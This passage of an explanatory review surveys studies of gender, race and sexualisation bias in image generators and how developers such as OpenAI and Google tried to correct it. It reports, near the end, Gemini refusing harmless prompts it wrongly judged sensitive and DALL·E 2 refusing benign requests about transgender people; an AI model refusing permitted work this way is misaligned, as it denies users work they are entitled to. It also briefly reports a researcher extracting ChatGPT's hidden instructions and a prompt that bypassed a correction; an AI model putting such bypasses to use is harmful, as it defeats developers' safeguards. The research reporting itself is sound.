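Naming one characteristic in a prompt can change another in the images. Luo and colleagues found that women made up 50.9 per cent of the tennis players generated by SDXL Turbo, one of the faster versions of Stable Diffusion, but 21.9 per cent when the prompt specified a South Asian player.

Gupta and Brown also measured sensitivity to wording, using the standard deviation of the share of men across their five templates. It averaged 9.6 points for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.3 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, so they conclude that newer models are more sensitive. But each template had only 20 pictures per job, so chance could account for much of the measured sensitivity. If the true share of men were 50 per cent for every template, independent samples would still differ with a standard deviation of 11 points. Chance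 contributes much less for jobs that are almost entirely male.

Kolli and colleagues found that the gender of the people pictured hardly changed when prompts put them in different settings. They generated 66,240 pictures of 92 jobs with FLUX.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image. Some prompts named only the job, some added a related place and activity, and others added an unrelated place and activity, such as a doctor exercising in a park. GPT-5-mini labelled 30 features of each picture, including gender, clothing and lighting, and its labels largely matched those of three human annotators on a sample of 1,200 pictures.

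Between 98 and 100 per cent of the dancers were women, and at least 94 per cent of the mechanics were men, with little difference between settings. The researchers chose these jobs to illustrate persistent associations, so the jobs aren't typical of all 92.

To measure how much one label dominates, Kolli and colleagues used

BI = 1 − H(p)/log n

Here n is the number of possible labels, p is their distribution and H is its entropy, which is largest when all labels are equally common. A 50–50 split between men and women gives 0, a 90–10 split gives 0.53, and a single gender gives 1. Averaged over all 30 features, the value for a typical job fell slightly in unrelated settings, from 0.724 to 0.694, while the value for all jobs pooled together rose from 0.452 to 0.499. The unrelated settings made the jobs look more alike without making the pictures of a typical job more uniform.

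Kolli and colleagues also report that 93.3 per cent of the associations between jobs and labels held when the wording changed. This is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because the average label appeared in only about 1 per cent of the pictures. A label that rare can't change much, and a statistical test will seldom detect any change that does occur.

The results don't contradict the hospital study. Kolli and colleagues paraphrased prompts and changed the places and activities in them, while Vandewiele and colleagues added adjectives that have their own associations with gender. Images of nurses still showed women in both studies. Adjectives can have more effect on jobs that a model depicts less consistently as one gender, such as surgeon in FLUX.1.

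### German prompts and users' judgments

In *BAFIS* (2026), Klassert, Ulges and Fu generated 21,140 pictures from English and German prompts with DALL·E 3, Midjourney v6.1, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Playground v2.5 and FLUX.1. They labelled the faces with FairFace and excluded pictures without a visible face. Overall, DALL·E 3 produced about as many women as men, FLUX.1 produced more women, and the other three produced more men.

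The share of White faces from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium rose from 67.7 per cent with English prompts to 96.7 per cent with German ones. DALL·E 3's share stayed below 50 per cent in both languages. It automatically rewrites prompts and translates German ones into English, which may help explain why its results differed.

A neutral prompt is also harder to write in German, where the usual word for an accountant, *Buchhalter*, is grammatically masculine and the feminine form is *Buchhalterin*. When prompted with the masculine forms of occupations, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Playground produced images of men more than 80 per cent of the time. Some users would read these words as referring to men, so the result reflects both a skew in the models and a convention of the language.

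Klassert and colleagues compared the pictures with German employment statistics and found no amplification. In technical jobs, for example, every model except Playground drew a smaller share of men than the statistics show. This differs from Zhou and colleagues' result, but the two studies used different models and countries. The German comparison also matches broad employment sectors to groups of jobs that don't fully correspond, so opposite skews can cancel out within a sector. Some of the German prompts use feminine job titles, which would raise the share of women if the researchers included those prompts in this comparison.

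They then asked website visitors to compare two models' pictures for the same prompt and vote on bias, image quality and fit to the prompt. From 459 comparisons, they calculated Elo ratings, a chess system in which a larger gap means the higher-rated side has a greater expected chance of winning. DALL·E 3 came first for bias with 1,114 points, followed by Midjourney with 1,024. With that gap, DALL·E 3 would be expected to win about 63 per cent of decided votes between the two.

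In the English comparisons, Midjourney scored 1,061 to DALL·E 3's 1,050, even though DALL·E 3's pictures were more balanced by the researchers' measurements. The 11-point gap is close to a tie, since it gives Midjourney an expected win rate of less than 52 per cent. FLUX.1 ranked near the bottom for bias, and its tendency to draw women didn't improve its ratings.

Visitors saw at most four pictures per model, all for one prompt. A model that draws women as mechanics 20 per cent of the time would still produce four men in 41 per cent of attempts, so a visitor who saw four men could not tell whether the model ever draws women. The researchers also defined bias in terms of "existing societal expectations". One visitor could take this to mean equal numbers of men and women, and another could take it to mean the usual mix in the profession.

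## Audits that prompt for people outside work

Many prompts don't mention a job, such as requests for pictures of families, hobbies or someone from a particular country. Audits of these prompts measure different things: which groups are missing, how a model portrays the people it shows, and how alike the members of one group look. A model could include Ethiopians in one in ten pictures of "a person" and still draw all of them as poor. It could also draw Ethiopians in varied ways when a prompt names Ethiopia, but never include them when it doesn't.

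### Who appears as "a person"

Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, prompted DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1 for a person and had crowd workers label 50 pictures from each. Men made up 70 per cent of the people in DALL·E 2's pictures, but women made up 66 per cent of those in Stable Diffusion's. At least 70 per cent of the people in each model's pictures looked White. The workers labelled nobody in DALL·E 2's pictures as East Asian, Southeast Asian or Middle Eastern, and nobody in Stable Diffusion's as Latino or Middle Eastern. With samples this small, a rare group can be missing by chance.

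Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, generated 50 pictures for each of 136 prompts with Stable Diffusion 2.1. They used prompts covering 27 countries, following the pattern "a front-facing photo of a person from India", and compared the pictures using the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings. The table shows how similar the pictures of "a person" were to those from more specific prompts.

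| Compared with | Similarity to "a person" |
|---|---|
| Man | 0.64 |
| Woman | 0.59 |
| Person of nonbinary gender | 0.41 |
| Person from the USA | 0.77 |
| Person from Australia | 0.74 |
| Person from Ethiopia | 0.34 |
| Person from Papua New Guinea | 0.31 |

Ghosh and Caliskan conclude that the model's default person is a light-skinned Western man. Their evidence is much stronger for "light-skinned" and "Western" than for "man", since the gap between men and women is only 0.05 and reversed for some countries. For example, "a person from Egypt" was closer to an Egyptian woman (0.61) than to an Egyptian man (0.44). Both studies support a White default, but they disagree about a male one. Kim and colleagues estimate that women make up more than 60 per cent of the people in pictures that two newer models generated from an empty prompt. This also counts against a universal male default, although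 an empty prompt isn't the same as "a person".

The Western default extends to things and places. Naik and Nushi generated pictures of everyday situations, such as weddings and parks, with no country in the prompt and compared them with pictures of the same situations in 12 named countries. The pictures with no country named were generally closest to those for the United States, Germany and Australia, and farthest from those for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues found that 99 per cent of Stable Diffusion's front doors and 96 per cent of its kitchens were closer to its North American versions than to its Asian or African ones. The comparison did not include Europe, so a European-looking door would probably have counted as North American.

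### Traits, wealth and poverty

Bianchi and colleagues also used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 faces for each of ten descriptions. "An attractive person" produced faces with features such as pale skin and blue eyes. "A poor person" and "a thug" produced dark-skinned faces, and "a terrorist" produced brown faces with dark hair and beards. The couples generated for "a happy couple" all appeared to be a man and a woman. The researchers published random samples but no counts for these descriptions, so the exact size of the skews is unknown.

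Prompts that contradicted a stereotype often failed to remove it. Most pictures of "a white poor person" still showed darker skin, combined with features such as blue eyes. When the prompt asked for an African man with a mansion, the model still drew a simple or broken-down building. Describing the man as wealthy put him in a suit but didn't change the house. For "a disabled woman leading a meeting", DALL·E drew a woman who seemed to be listening to someone else. The problem disappeared when the researchers replaced "disabled" with "blonde". They chose striking examples on purpose, so these cases don't show how often such failures happened.

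Naik and Nushi found that 60 per cent of Stable Diffusion 1's pictures for "a male administrative assistant" showed women, and 24 per cent of those for "a female police officer" showed men. Software labelled the pictures, so some of the mismatches may be labelling errors, but errors alone are unlikely to explain the 60 per cent figure.

For personality traits, Naik and Nushi tested only DALL·E 2, because Stable Diffusion often drew no people. Fourteen traits produced only men, including flattering ones such as "intelligent", "rational" and "decisive" and unflattering ones such as "gullible", "boastful" and "egoistic". Women were at least as common as men for only five traits, which were "sensitive", "affectionate", "harmonious", "supportive" and "warm". White figures were common for both "competent" and "egoistic", while "ambitious" and "determined" had the strongest association with Black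 figures.

All these results concern models released in 2022.

### Sexualised pictures of women

Ghosh and Caliskan began studying sexualisation only after they noticed that Stable Diffusion's safety filter was replacing some pictures with black squares, most often when the prompt asked for women from certain countries. They then ran a detector that estimates how likely a picture is to be "sexy", meaning sexually explicit but not pornographic. The average score was 0.26 for "a woman" and 0.04 for "a man". The table shows the averages for women from 11 countries.

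| Country | "Sexy" score | Country | "Sexy" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 0.77 | Egypt | 0.28 |
| Colombia | 0.73 | Australia | 0.23 |
| Peru | 0.63 | UK | 0.16 |
| Mexico | 0.62 | Ethiopia | 0.14 |
| India | 0.39 | Japan | 0.13 |
| USA | 0.32 | | |

The high scores are for Latin American women, although the title refers to women of colour. Egyptian women scored slightly lower than American women, and Ethiopian and Japanese women scored lowest. The researchers include Indian and Egyptian women in their conclusion because the pictures emphasised these women's breasts and hips, whereas most pictures of American and European women were headshots.

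The exact scores are doubtful. The detector divides its probability among five categories, so the averages should add up to no more than one, but Colombia's averages for "sexy" (0.73) and "neutral" (0.51) add up to 1.24. The filter also replaced 17 of 150 pictures for Colombia, Venezuela and Peru with black squares, which may have lowered those countries' scores. The skew towards Latin American women is large enough that some error would not remove it, and it fits what Birhane and colleagues found in LAION's captions for "Latina".

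Later studies don't settle whether newer models do the same. Gupta and Brown retested several generations of Stable Diffusion, but only with prompts about jobs. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) asked viewers to rate how sexualised pictures looked, but it compared genders and positive, neutral and negative prompts, not nationalities. Viewers gave higher ratings to pictures of both men and women when the prompts were negative, and especially low ratings to pictures of women from neutral prompts.

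### How alike the members of a group look

Pictures of a group can show nearly the same face even when the group appears often and in respectable settings. Ghosh and Caliskan compared the 50 pictures from each prompt with one another. They report variances of 0.1 to 0.12 for people from the USA, the UK, Germany, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but less than 0.01 for people from Papua New Guinea, Egypt, Bangladesh and Ethiopia. They interpret the low values as a sign that the model generates uniform pictures of these groups.

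That interpretation is plausible but uncertain. The researchers seem to have computed the variance of the similarities between pictures. If every pair of pictures had a similarity of 0.3, the variance would be zero even though the pictures differed greatly. The average similarity would be a more direct measure. CLIP may also be worse at distinguishing faces that were rare in its training data.

Naik and Nushi found a related problem when they added a gender to job prompts. Asking DALL·E 2 for "a female announcer" produced women, who were missing when the prompt didn't name a gender, but they were mostly East Asian and the pictures varied little. The pictures' FID, measured against photographs from an image search, was 237, worse than the 164 for "a male announcer". The researchers suggest that the lack of variety may explain much of the difference.

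### Transgender and non-binary people

*Stereotypes and Smut* (Ungless, Ross and Lauscher, 2023) examines how image models portray transgender and non-binary people. Because gender identity isn't visible in a picture, the researchers named it in the prompts. Six annotators labelled 984 pictures from DALL·E mini, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Twelve per cent of the pictures for prompts with "trans" or "transgender" contained real or implied nudity, as did 14 per cent of those for "two-spirit", a term for some Indigenous North American identities. Both shares were significantly higher than for prompts such as "a woman" or "a man". Prompts with "cisgender" (not transgender) also led to nudity in 8 per cent of pictures, so the researchers suspect that the letters "gender" may contribute. Pictures of Two-Spirit people were the least realistic, and typically showed approximations of traditional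 Indigenous clothing. Text or symbols appeared in 28 per cent of the pictures for non-binary identities, and a flag appeared in 18 per cent of those for "queer". Most pictures across the whole set showed only White people.

Safety filters could also remove these groups altogether. Stable Diffusion's filter blacked out pictures for "transgender" more often than for any other identity, but pornographic pictures still got through. DALL·E 2 refused some prompts for a smiling transgender person stroking a dog, but accepted the same request for "a person". Ungless and colleagues suspect the filter reacted to the combination of "stroking" and the identity word.

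For *Un-Straightening Generative AI*, Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2025) held a workshop in which 13 queer artists used DALL·E 3 and GPT-4. The artists complained of too little sexuality with DALL·E 3, and struggled with what the researchers call "hyper-positivity and anti-sexuality". The workshop was too small to show how common the problem is, but it suggests that blocking sexual content can also restrict how queer people depict themselves.

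### Everyday activities in newer models

*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* covers far more of ordinary life, with 3,217 prompts spanning 1,405 activities, 737 places, 500 objects and 575 occupations. The activities come from US crowd workers' descriptions of what they had recently done. Typical prompts are "a person is mowing the lawn" and "a person and a truck". Replacing "a person" with "an individual", "someone", "a friend" or "a colleague" made no significant difference to the overall gender balance.

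The researchers generated 40 pictures for each wording with each of two versions of FLUX.1 and with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, 3.5 Medium and 3.5 Large, for a total of 3,217,000 pictures. A program detected the people, and a second model labelled each one from a cropped image so that a kitchen or a car in the background would not influence the label. The researchers removed pictures with no identifiable person and pictures that showed both men and women. They also dropped a prompt from a model's results if fewer than 100 usable pictures remained for it, which left 2,293,295 pictures overall.

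A clustering program grouped similar prompts. The table gives the average percentage of pictures that showed women, across all five models.

| Prompts | Clusters with many women | Clusters with few women |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | Baby care 88, crafts 85, shopping 83, yoga 83, baking 76 | Football 2, mowing 3, car maintenance 8, gaming 9, watching television 13 |
| Household chores | Laundry 68, dishes 66, making the bed 65, cleaning the bathroom 62 | Outdoor work 5, mowing 15 |
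| Work and money | Teaching 63, work with animals 62, writing 59 | Regular work 34, making money 24 |
| Places | Schools 68, childcare 60, shops 55 | Car-related places 7, baseball 7, industrial workplaces 9 |
| Objects | Underwear and swimwear 83, jewellery 77, furniture 64 | Metal objects 21, vehicles 26, musical instruments 27 |

Mowing has two figures because the researchers regrouped the prompts when they analysed chores.

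Indoor chores leaned only moderately towards women. Vacuuming and sweeping were 56 per cent female, and cooking was closer to an even split than baking. Outdoor chores were much more lopsided. Results skewed male overall, especially for places, where the most female cluster reached only 68 per cent. Larger models were not noticeably more balanced than smaller ones.

Occupations produced the most extreme results, and most occupation prompts generated almost only men. For objects, the most common share of women was around 40 per cent, and few objects produced only one gender. Audits of jobs therefore make the models look more polarised than they are for many other prompts.

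It is harder to say whether the models exaggerate reality in these settings, because activities have no equivalent of labour statistics. For chores, the study mainly compares its results with research from 1989. The filtering may also affect the results. If 40 pictures of a party show only men, 20 show only women and 40 show both, excluding the mixed pictures makes the share of women 33 per cent, although women appear in 60 of the 100 pictures.

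### Searching for skewed prompts

Even 3,217 prompts are a tiny fraction of what users might type. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, built a program that looks for prompts with a strong skew. A language model, with instructions not to mention gender or race, writes a prompt one token at a time. At each step the program tries several continuations, starts generating pictures from them and has a simple classifier read the image model's internal activations to estimate who will appear. It keeps the continuations with the highest scores:

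J(s) = ln P(s) + λ · ln P(a | s)

P(s) is the probability that the language model gives to the prompt s, so the first term favours natural sentences. P(a | s) is the average probability that the pictures will show the target group a, for instance men, and λ sets how much this counts. Suppose that a plain prompt has ln P(s) = −20 and a 50 per cent chance of showing a man, while a more unusual one has −24 and 90 per cent. The plain prompt scores higher at λ = 1 (−20.7 against −24.1), but the unusual one scores higher at λ = 10 (−25.1 against −26.9). Without the first term, such a search tends to produce gibberish, such as "nurse kerala matplotlib tbody", which an older method found.

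Adding a few words to a prompt could greatly change the gender balance of the images. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, men made up 58 per cent of artists, but 79 per cent when the prompt included "focusing intently". When it included "ethereally beautiful" instead, 84 per cent were women. Adding "with intense focus" raised the share of men among scientists from 65 to 95 per cent.

The search also worked for prompts that didn't mention a job. Some of these pictures had no gender label, so the table gives women's share of the labelled pictures.

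| Prompts about a person | Without the search | Searching for men | Searching for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an object | 0% | 33% | 78% |
| Doing an activity | 50% | 9% | 52% |
| In a context | 50% | 11% | 69% |
| In a place | 45% | 36% | 53% |

The 0 per cent figure comes from very few labelled pictures, because only a tenth of that set had a gender label. For activities, the search easily found prompts that produced men but hardly any that produced more women than usual.

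The results show two weaknesses of fixed prompt lists. A list can appear balanced because opposite skews cancel out. On a standard list of occupations, Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced 53 per cent men overall, although many individual jobs were skewed towards men or women. A model can also pass a test that resembles the prompts its developers used to correct it. A version fine-tuned for balance produced 49 per cent men on the standard list but 76 per cent on prompts from the search.

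Much of that increase occurred without the search. When Plitsis and colleagues told the language model to write subtly stereotyped prompts, the corrected version produced 73 per cent men. Some of the discovered prompts are also less neutral than intended. One published example mentions a doctor's commitment to "her" patient, and another puts an engineer in a red dress. Because the search looks for extreme cases, its figures don't estimate what a typical user sees. The search also needs access to a model's internal activations, so outsiders can't run it directly on most commercial products.

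### Grammatical gender

In languages such as French and German, a prompt's grammar can have a similar effect. For *Beyond Content*, Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025) chose 200 words whose grammatical gender contradicts the gender stereotype, such as the feminine French *une sentinelle* (a guard) and the masculine German *Wildfang* (roughly "tomboy"). They generated 28,800 pictures with DALL·E 3, Ideogram 3 and FLUX 1.1 Pro, using prompts in French, Spanish, German, Italian and Russian and their English and Chinese translations.

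Masculine words produced men in 73 per cent of the pictures with an identifiable gender, compared with 22 per cent for their English translations. Feminine words had little effect, producing women in 38 per cent, compared with an average of 35 per cent for English in the researchers' detailed results, although their summary gives 28. With DALL·E 3, the share of women was 28 percentage points lower for feminine German words than for their English translations.

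Translation may account for part of the masculine effect. The English word "tomboy" means a girl by definition, so the English prompt can specify a gender that the original leaves more open. The translated prompts also contained other masculine or feminine words that agreed with the noun, so the noun alone doesn't produce the effect.

Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, seem to contradict this result. They evaluated more than 1.8 million pictures from five models in nine languages, with prompts for 150 occupations and 20 adjectives, and found no clear link between a language's use of grammatical gender and the size of the skew. But they measured the average distance from an equal split:

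MAD = average of |P − 0.5|

P is the share of one gender in the pictures for a prompt. If the pictures for a job go from 90 per cent women in English to 90 per cent men in Spanish, the measure is 0.4 in both languages. Grammar can therefore change which gender appears more often without changing this measure. Saeed and colleagues measured the direction of the change, using words chosen to reveal it.

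A low value can also mean that the model didn't understand the prompt. For prompts in languages a model wasn't trained on, Friedrich and colleagues found values near what coin flips would give, about 0.04 on average with 100 pictures, and the pictures often had little to do with the job.

The German gender star, as in *Jurist\*in* for a lawyer of any gender, reduced the skew only slightly. Using it often changed the person in the image from a man to a woman but seldom the reverse, probably because the text encoder splits off the feminine ending and treats it much as it does in *Juristin*, a female lawyer.

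### Editing photographs

Saravanan, Kocielnik and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Social Bias in Downstream Applications of Text-to-Image Foundation Models*, tested whether Stable Diffusion 2.1 preserves a person's apparent gender and skin colour when it edits an uploaded portrait. The program adds noise to the portrait, then removes the noise guided by a new prompt. A setting called strength determines how much noise it adds. At 1.0, little of the original remains.

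The researchers edited real and generated portraits of Black and White men and women to show them as doctors and chief executives, both highly paid jobs, or as dishwashers and fast-food workers. The table shows how often CLIP assigned the edited person a different gender, averaged over the real and generated portraits.

| Strength | Women, high-paid jobs | Men, high-paid jobs | Women, low-paid jobs | Men, low-paid jobs |
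|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 11% | 8% | 4% | 21% |
| 0.8 (default) | 38% | 7% | 21% | 39% |
| 1.0 | 78% | 6% | 39% | 49% |

Saravanan and colleagues emphasise the contrast between 78 and 6 per cent, but they measured it at a strength where the model nearly generates a new picture. At the default strength, the gap for high-paid jobs is still about 31 points. Edits into high-paid jobs also lightened Black people's skin in the real photographs, slightly at the default strength and strongly at 1.0.

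Newer editors take instructions and preserve the original better, but they still change skin tone. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026), three editors, including FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Edit, lightened skin in 62 to 71 per cent of their outputs. The rate was 72 to 75 per cent for Indian and Black people, 54 per cent for East Asian people and 44 per cent for White people. Because the editors also lightened many White people's skin, part of the effect may be a general tendency to brighten portraits. But brightening alone is unlikely to explain why apparent race changed in 14 per cent of the edits of Indian people and 1 per cent of those of White people.

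*A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) found little or no gender or skin-tone bias in how well most models carried out the requested edit. However, the models made more unrequested changes to men than to women, and in a test that also compared skin tones, dark-skinned men fared worst with every model.

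## What developers and users found in released products

Asking ChatGPT for a picture of a doctor tests the whole product, not just the image model. The company that runs it can refuse the request, rewrite it before the image model receives it or block the finished picture, and it can change any of these steps without telling users. Outsiders see only the request and the picture, while the company can inspect every step and choose what to publish.

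With DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT, for example, a request went through these steps, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023):

1. Classifiers and lists of blocked terms checked the request, and ChatGPT could refuse it.
2. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, turned the request into a more detailed prompt.
3. DALL·E 3 generated a picture from the new prompt.
4. Another classifier checked the picture and could block it.

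The last step, in which a classifier screens the finished pictures, can also change who appears. If the model produces 50 pictures of women and 50 of men, and the classifier blocks ten pictures of women and two of men as too revealing, women make up 40 of the 88 pictures that users see, or 45 per cent.

### OpenAI's first warning about DALL·E 2

In April 2022, when OpenAI gave a limited group of people access to DALL·E 2, it published a document on the system's risks. In the document's examples, the prompt "lawyer" produced mostly white men and "a flight attendant" produced women. A Vox article listed in the AI Incident Database reprinted both sets of pictures. OpenAI soon tested another prompt, "a ceo", in an experiment on data filtering, and a model trained on filtered data drew almost only men.

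OpenAI called the analysis preliminary and offered no solution, as Vice reported. The few pictures chosen as illustrations show that OpenAI knew of the problem before most people could use the product, but they can't be used to measure how large the skew is.

### The change of July 2022

On 18 July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique to make DALL·E 2's pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". It applied when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, as in "firefighter". OpenAI said the technique worked "at the system level" but did not explain what it did.

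The only result in the announcement came from an internal evaluation, in which users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI didn't publish the shares of users who said this before and after. If the figure compares those shares, at most about 8 per cent of users said it before, and the rise could have been from 1 to 12 per cent or from 8 to 96 per cent.

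The question also doesn't test whether the pictures matched the world's population, which was the stated aim. A user could truthfully say that a set of ten firefighters included people of diverse backgrounds even if eight of them were white men. To test the match, OpenAI would have had to count the people from each group in the pictures and compare their shares with population figures.

Users soon worked out how the technique probably operated. According to a news report summarised in the AI Incident Database, researchers noticed that DALL·E 2 seemed to be adding words such as "black" and "female" to prompts. One test was to ask for a person holding a sign and end the prompt where the sign's text should begin. Some of the signs showed one of those words. If the system had added "black" to the end of the prompt, the image model would have treated it as the sign's text. DALL·E 2 usually garbled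 lettering, so these legible words are unlikely to be a coincidence. The test doesn't show how often the system added words or how it chose them.

It is also unclear how much the change achieved. In an audit published in 2023, Luccioni and colleagues still found few women in DALL·E 2's images of workers. They may have collected the images from a version of the service without the technique, or the technique may have had little effect with the prompts they used.

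### Why DALL·E 3's default person was a young white woman

Before releasing DALL·E 3, OpenAI gave an early version to a small number of testers on ChatGPT and Discord and analysed more than 100,000 of their requests. The people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female. Most audits of images of occupations find a skew towards men instead.

The most likely reason is the mix of requests. An audit uses neutral prompts about jobs, but the testers asked for whatever they wanted, and many may have asked for women. For example, if 600 of 1,000 requests named a woman, and the other 400 were neutral and produced 30 per cent women, women would appear in 600 + 120 = 720 pictures, or 72 per cent, even though the model produces more men than women when the prompt doesn't specify gender.

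OpenAI's later figures support this explanation. In 2025 the company tested DALL·E 3 on prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor", and 86 per cent of the people in the images were men. The kind of request may not account for the whole difference, because the product had changed between the two measurements. DALL·E 3's looser training-data filter could also have raised the share of women, but it is unlikely to be the main reason, because OpenAI describes the model's biases as similar to DALL·E 2's.

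The early version also tended to sexualise people, especially women, even when the prompt didn't ask for it. The prompt "two men chasing a woman as she runs away" could lead to suggestive pictures. To reduce this, OpenAI's system reruns the prompt when the output classifier flags a picture, and uses the classifier to steer the denoising away from such content. On prompts chosen to provoke the problem, the rate of such pictures fell to 0.7 per cent. The finished product doesn't show how often this correction was needed.

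### Rewriting the prompt

In response to the testers' pictures, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions for writing DALL·E 3 prompts. If a request didn't specify a person's appearance, ChatGPT was to add more varied descriptions, a step OpenAI calls grounding. For "A portrait of a veterinarian", ChatGPT wrote several different scenes and described the person in each.

OpenAI compared versions of the system by scoring whether ChatGPT changed the prompts it was supposed to change, and how race and gender were distributed in the changed prompts. OpenAI also tried having a second language model rewrite those prompts again.

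| ChatGPT's instructions | No second rewrite | Second rewrite by GPT-4 | Second rewrite by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned for diversity | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0 because a second rewrite would have made the product slower and more complex. That version scored 3.2 points higher than the untuned system, about a fifth of the best system's 16.3-point improvement. The second rewrite helped much more than the new instructions did.

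The scores combine several sub-tasks, and OpenAI warns that the scores are meaningful only relative to each other. They also apply to prompts rather than pictures, so a score of 64.0 doesn't mean that 64 per cent of pictures were diverse. OpenAI gives no count of the people shown before and after the change.

OpenAI acknowledges that rewriting a prompt can change its meaning, introduce new biases and go against what the user wants. In one of its examples, a request for tiny potato kings in a potato palace came back with a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman among the potato citizens. Adding the word "Japanese" to a description of an old man reading in a park changed the background as well as the man. In a picture of two musicians, describing the guitarist as Asian also made the violinist look Asian, although describing him as African had no such effect on her. This is another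 example of the binding problem, which means even a well-chosen description can be applied to the wrong person.

OpenAI also found that some prompts could bypass the correction, such as one about two employees of "The Bank of the People" holding signs that read "we the people".

### What users could see of the rewriting

*ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article, recounts how the researcher Derek Leben extracted ChatGPT's hidden instructions in December 2023. The instructions required the language model to specify gender and ancestry in its image descriptions, and to give different ancestries "EQUAL probability". This differs from the policy OpenAI announced in 2022, since the world's ancestries are not equally common. Leben and Vincent Conitzer reported that the rule was gone a month later.

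The rule's disappearance might explain why two measurements of DALL·E 3 conflict. Klassert and colleagues found a fairly balanced mix, but OpenAI's test in 2025 found mostly men and mostly White people. Both results could be correct if OpenAI tested through ChatGPT after the rule was gone, while Klassert and colleagues used a service that still diversified prompts. Differences in the test prompts and classifiers may also have contributed, and neither study isolates the effect of prompt rewriting.

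Popular AI also collected complaints. In July 2022 a user making storyboards found that a character's ethnicity changed from one picture to the next. In January 2024 a developer asked for a picture of a girl named Kate making pizza with friends, and the rewritten prompt described the children as Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern. The developer could see this because OpenAI's programming interface returned the rewritten text. These reports don't show how common the problem is, but the second documents its cause, which can't be established from a picture alone.

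When a language model adds details to a prompt, a user with an exact picture in mind loses control over the result, even if the details have nothing to do with diversity. In an experiment that Popular AI describes, 1,891 people wrote more than 18,000 prompts to reproduce given pictures. DALL·E 3 did better than DALL·E 2, but automatic rewriting reduced its advantage by 58 per cent.

### Google's Gemini in February 2024

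In early February 2024, Google added image generation to its chatbot, Gemini, using a model called Imagen 2. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users posted pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complained that Gemini apparently refused to show white people. About three weeks after the launch, Google suspended the generation of images of people.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, wrote that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Raghavan reasoned that someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts that it wrongly treated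 as sensitive. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any group, and said that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce exactly that.

OpenAI's 2022 rule, which applied to prompts that named no race or gender, shows how the fault with historical pictures could arise. "A firefighter" and "a German soldier in 1943" both meet that condition, but the historical setting largely determines what the soldier looked like. A program that only checks for words such as "white" or "woman" would treat both prompts the same way. Google didn't disclose whether its tuning changed users' prompts or the image model itself, so the episode can't be counted as evidence against one particular technique.

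The posted pictures were a selection, and Google published no figure for how many requests went wrong, but its admission confirms that the pictures reflected real faults in the product. Google let users generate images of people again in August 2024 with a newer model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying subscribers.

### GPT-4o's measurements

The most detailed figures from a developer since then are in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), which covers the image generator that replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT. OpenAI gave both generators prompts that did not specify people's appearance, some for one person and some for a group, such as three construction workers. It ran each prompt 20 times and labelled the pictures automatically.

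| Measure | DALL·E 3, one person | GPT-4o, one person | DALL·E 3, groups | GPT-4o, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 14% | 21% | 35% | 44% |
| White | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% | 88% | 62% |
| Prompts that produced more than one gender | 35% | 46% | 95% | 100% |
| Prompts that produced more than one race | 52% | 85% | 80% | 100% |

The racial mix changed much more than the gender mix. The share of Black people among the single figures rose from 0 to 19 per cent, while the share of East Asian people fell from 7 to 2 per cent. Neither system produced anyone with skin in the "very dark" category.

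The last two rows set a low bar, since they count a prompt if at least one of its 20 pictures shows a woman. A model that drew women 5 per cent of the time would include at least one in 64 per cent of sets of 20 (1 − 0.95²⁰). With GPT-4o, 54 per cent of the prompts for one person gave the same gender all 20 times.

OpenAI also reports the Shannon entropy, on a scale from 0 (one gender only) to 1 (an even split). If every prompt for one person had produced 21 per cent women, GPT-4o's score would have been

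−0.79 · log₂ 0.79 − 0.21 · log₂ 0.21 ≈ 0.74

The reported value is 0.27. If OpenAI calculated the entropy for each prompt and averaged the results, many prompts must have produced almost only men and some mostly women, much as in the audits of occupations, even though the overall share of women was 21 per cent.

OpenAI also tested for the kind of mistake Gemini had made, a connection the programmer Simon Willison drew on his blog. The test used prompts such as "The founding fathers", for which OpenAI expected no variation, and scored how often the people had the expected attributes. GPT-4o scored 97 per cent and DALL·E 3 scored 92. On these tests, GPT-4o showed more variety than DALL·E 3 where the prompt left room for it and slightly less where it didn't, so variety and accuracy don't have to conflict. But OpenAI wrote the test and describes the prompts only by example. Other researchers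 have since measured losses of factual accuracy in laboratory tests.

In the same document, OpenAI promised to keep working on the representation of women and to track progress using the entropy and the share of mixed prompts.

### What OpenAI reported in 2026

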